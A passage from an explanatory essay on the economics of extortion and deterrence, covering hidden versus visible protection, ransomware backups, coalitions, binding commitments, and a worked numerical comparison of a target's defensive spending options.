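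The size of this shift is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), used somewhat different data and methods and estimated that most of the prevented thefts moved to other states.

An extortion gang with many victims will sooner or later meet one with hidden protection, just as a chop shop will eventually receive a car with a hidden transmitter. The transmitter can put the chop shop out of business, but a hidden backup only costs a ransomware gang one payment. If 3% of victims had hidden backups and the gang couldn't tell which, it would lose about 3% of its income and carry on. Hidden protection therefore deters best when encountering it even once would seriously harm the extortionist, as with a counterthreat or evidence that leads to an arrest. It does much less to deter a kidnapper who plans to strike once, since his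 victim probably won't have it.

Extortion also differs from car theft in that an extortionist needs his target's consent. She can therefore deter him by convincing him that she won't pay, which she has to do openly.

If Bob cares only about himself, he will usually prefer visible protection, even if it leads Alice to target Carol instead. Ayres and Levitt estimated that an additional hidden device had benefited society by as much as 15 times its cost, but buyers received less than a tenth of that benefit. Too few people therefore buy one, which is the free-rider problem again. A coalition could solve this by paying for hidden protection and announcing how many members have it, but not which ones.

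### What to do first

A potential target should usually start with steps that she can reverse and that provoke nobody:

1. Find out who might threaten her and what they could damage.
2. Make backups, delete records she doesn't need, and move spare money out of easy reach.
3. Set up a surrogate goal if an agent makes decisions for her and she can make the goal believable.
4. Build up trade and join or form a coalition.
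5. Acquire a limited counterthreat, preferably one that the coalition controls.
6. Make binding commitments to refuse or to retaliate automatically.

The early steps also make the later ones safer. After making backups, Bob needs a less powerful button to deter Alice, so he has less reason to buy one that alarms her. If the security dilemma still leads to a fight, he loses $5,000 instead of $11,000. If research shows that Alice was never a danger, he can stop before he has spent money on a weapon or limited his own options.

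The opposite order may be better when a rival could commit first. In the earlier example, there was only a 5% chance that Alice had already bound herself to a $1,000 threat, and Bob did better to commit immediately than to investigate. Suppose he instead spends a month on backups and can then see whether she is bound. Ignoring the price of the backups, waiting costs him more than committing today if the chance that she will bind herself during that month is above 47%.

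As before, Bob shouldn't rush if the chance that Alice is already bound is 10% or more. Even when speed matters, he could make a commitment that lasts only until the backups are ready. This exposes him to the same danger if Alice is already bound, but it doesn't bind him permanently.

### Bob's $1,000 budget

Suppose Bob has $1,000 to spend on preparations, separate from the $10,000 that Alice can destroy. He is considering two mixes, each of which includes a pledge never to pay. One adds a button of his own and the other adds backups. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

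- Bob's $10,000 consists of business records, and he can borrow enough to pay any demand.
- Alice makes at most one threat. She chooses the most profitable demand, and makes no threat if none would be profitable on average.
- Pressing her button costs her $500, and she always presses it if he refuses.
- Bob doesn't know this. His estimate of the chance that she will press is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and he chooses whichever option then looks cheaper.
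- The pledge costs $400 to set up, and Bob forfeits $2,000 to a third party if he breaks it.
- Bob's button costs $600 and destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. He is certain to press it if she presses hers.
- The backups cost $600 and cut the harm from Alice's button to $4,000.
- Alice knows all of this except Bob's estimate, and his choice doesn't affect any other threatener.

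With the pledge and the backups, paying a $1,000 demand would cost Bob $3,000, including the forfeit, while refusing could cost him $4,000. He would pay only if he thought Alice was more than 75% likely to press. She therefore has a 25% chance of being paid, which is less than the 33% she needs to break even.

With the pledge and the button, refusing could cost him $11,000, so he would pay if he thought she was more than 27% likely to press. The chance of payment is 73% and the break-even probability is 71%, so the threat is just profitable. But Alice can do better by demanding more:

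| Bob buys | Cost | Alice's best demand | Chance that Bob pays | Break-even probability | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $4,750 | 53% | 10% | $7,240 |
| Pledge | $400 | $3,750 | 43% | 12% | $8,190 |
| Backups | $600 | $1,750 | 56% | 22% | $2,730 |
| Pledge and button | $1,000 | $3,250 | 52% | 43% | $7,990 |
| Pledge and backups | $1,000 | $750 | 31% | 40% | None, because she makes no threat |

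The losses don't include the cost of the preparations. Bob should choose both the pledge and the backups, since together they leave Alice with no profitable demand. The pledge alone would make him worse off than doing nothing, because Alice would still threaten him, and he would refuse more often or pay both her demand and the forfeit.

If Alice never hears of the pledge, she will demand $1,750 and expect a 56% chance of payment. Bob will pay only 6% of the time, and his average loss will be about $3,980. That is worse than having backups alone, but about half his average loss with the pledge and the button.

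If a stronger button destroyed $3,200 of Alice's money for the same price, the pledge and the button would also leave her with no profitable demand. Bob would still have reason to prefer the backups, because they can't start a fight and they also protect him from ordinary accidents.

### When doing nothing is best

The losses in the table occur only if someone like Alice comes along. If Bob thinks the chance of that is below about 13%, he should buy nothing. Between 13% and 15%, he should buy only the backups, and above 15% he should buy both the backups and the pledge. If the backups also save him money after accidents, the threshold for buying them is lower.

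Doing nothing is also sensible if potential threateners would lose more by carrying out a threat than they could gain, or if stopping them would cost more than they could take. The same applies if the only available defence would alarm people who currently have no quarrel with the target.

Even if Bob is certain that Alice will threaten him, he may do best by spending nothing. Suppose he can't back up his goods, so his only options are the pledge and the original button. The pledge raises his average loss, with or without the button. The button alone lowers it by less than $400 but costs $600.
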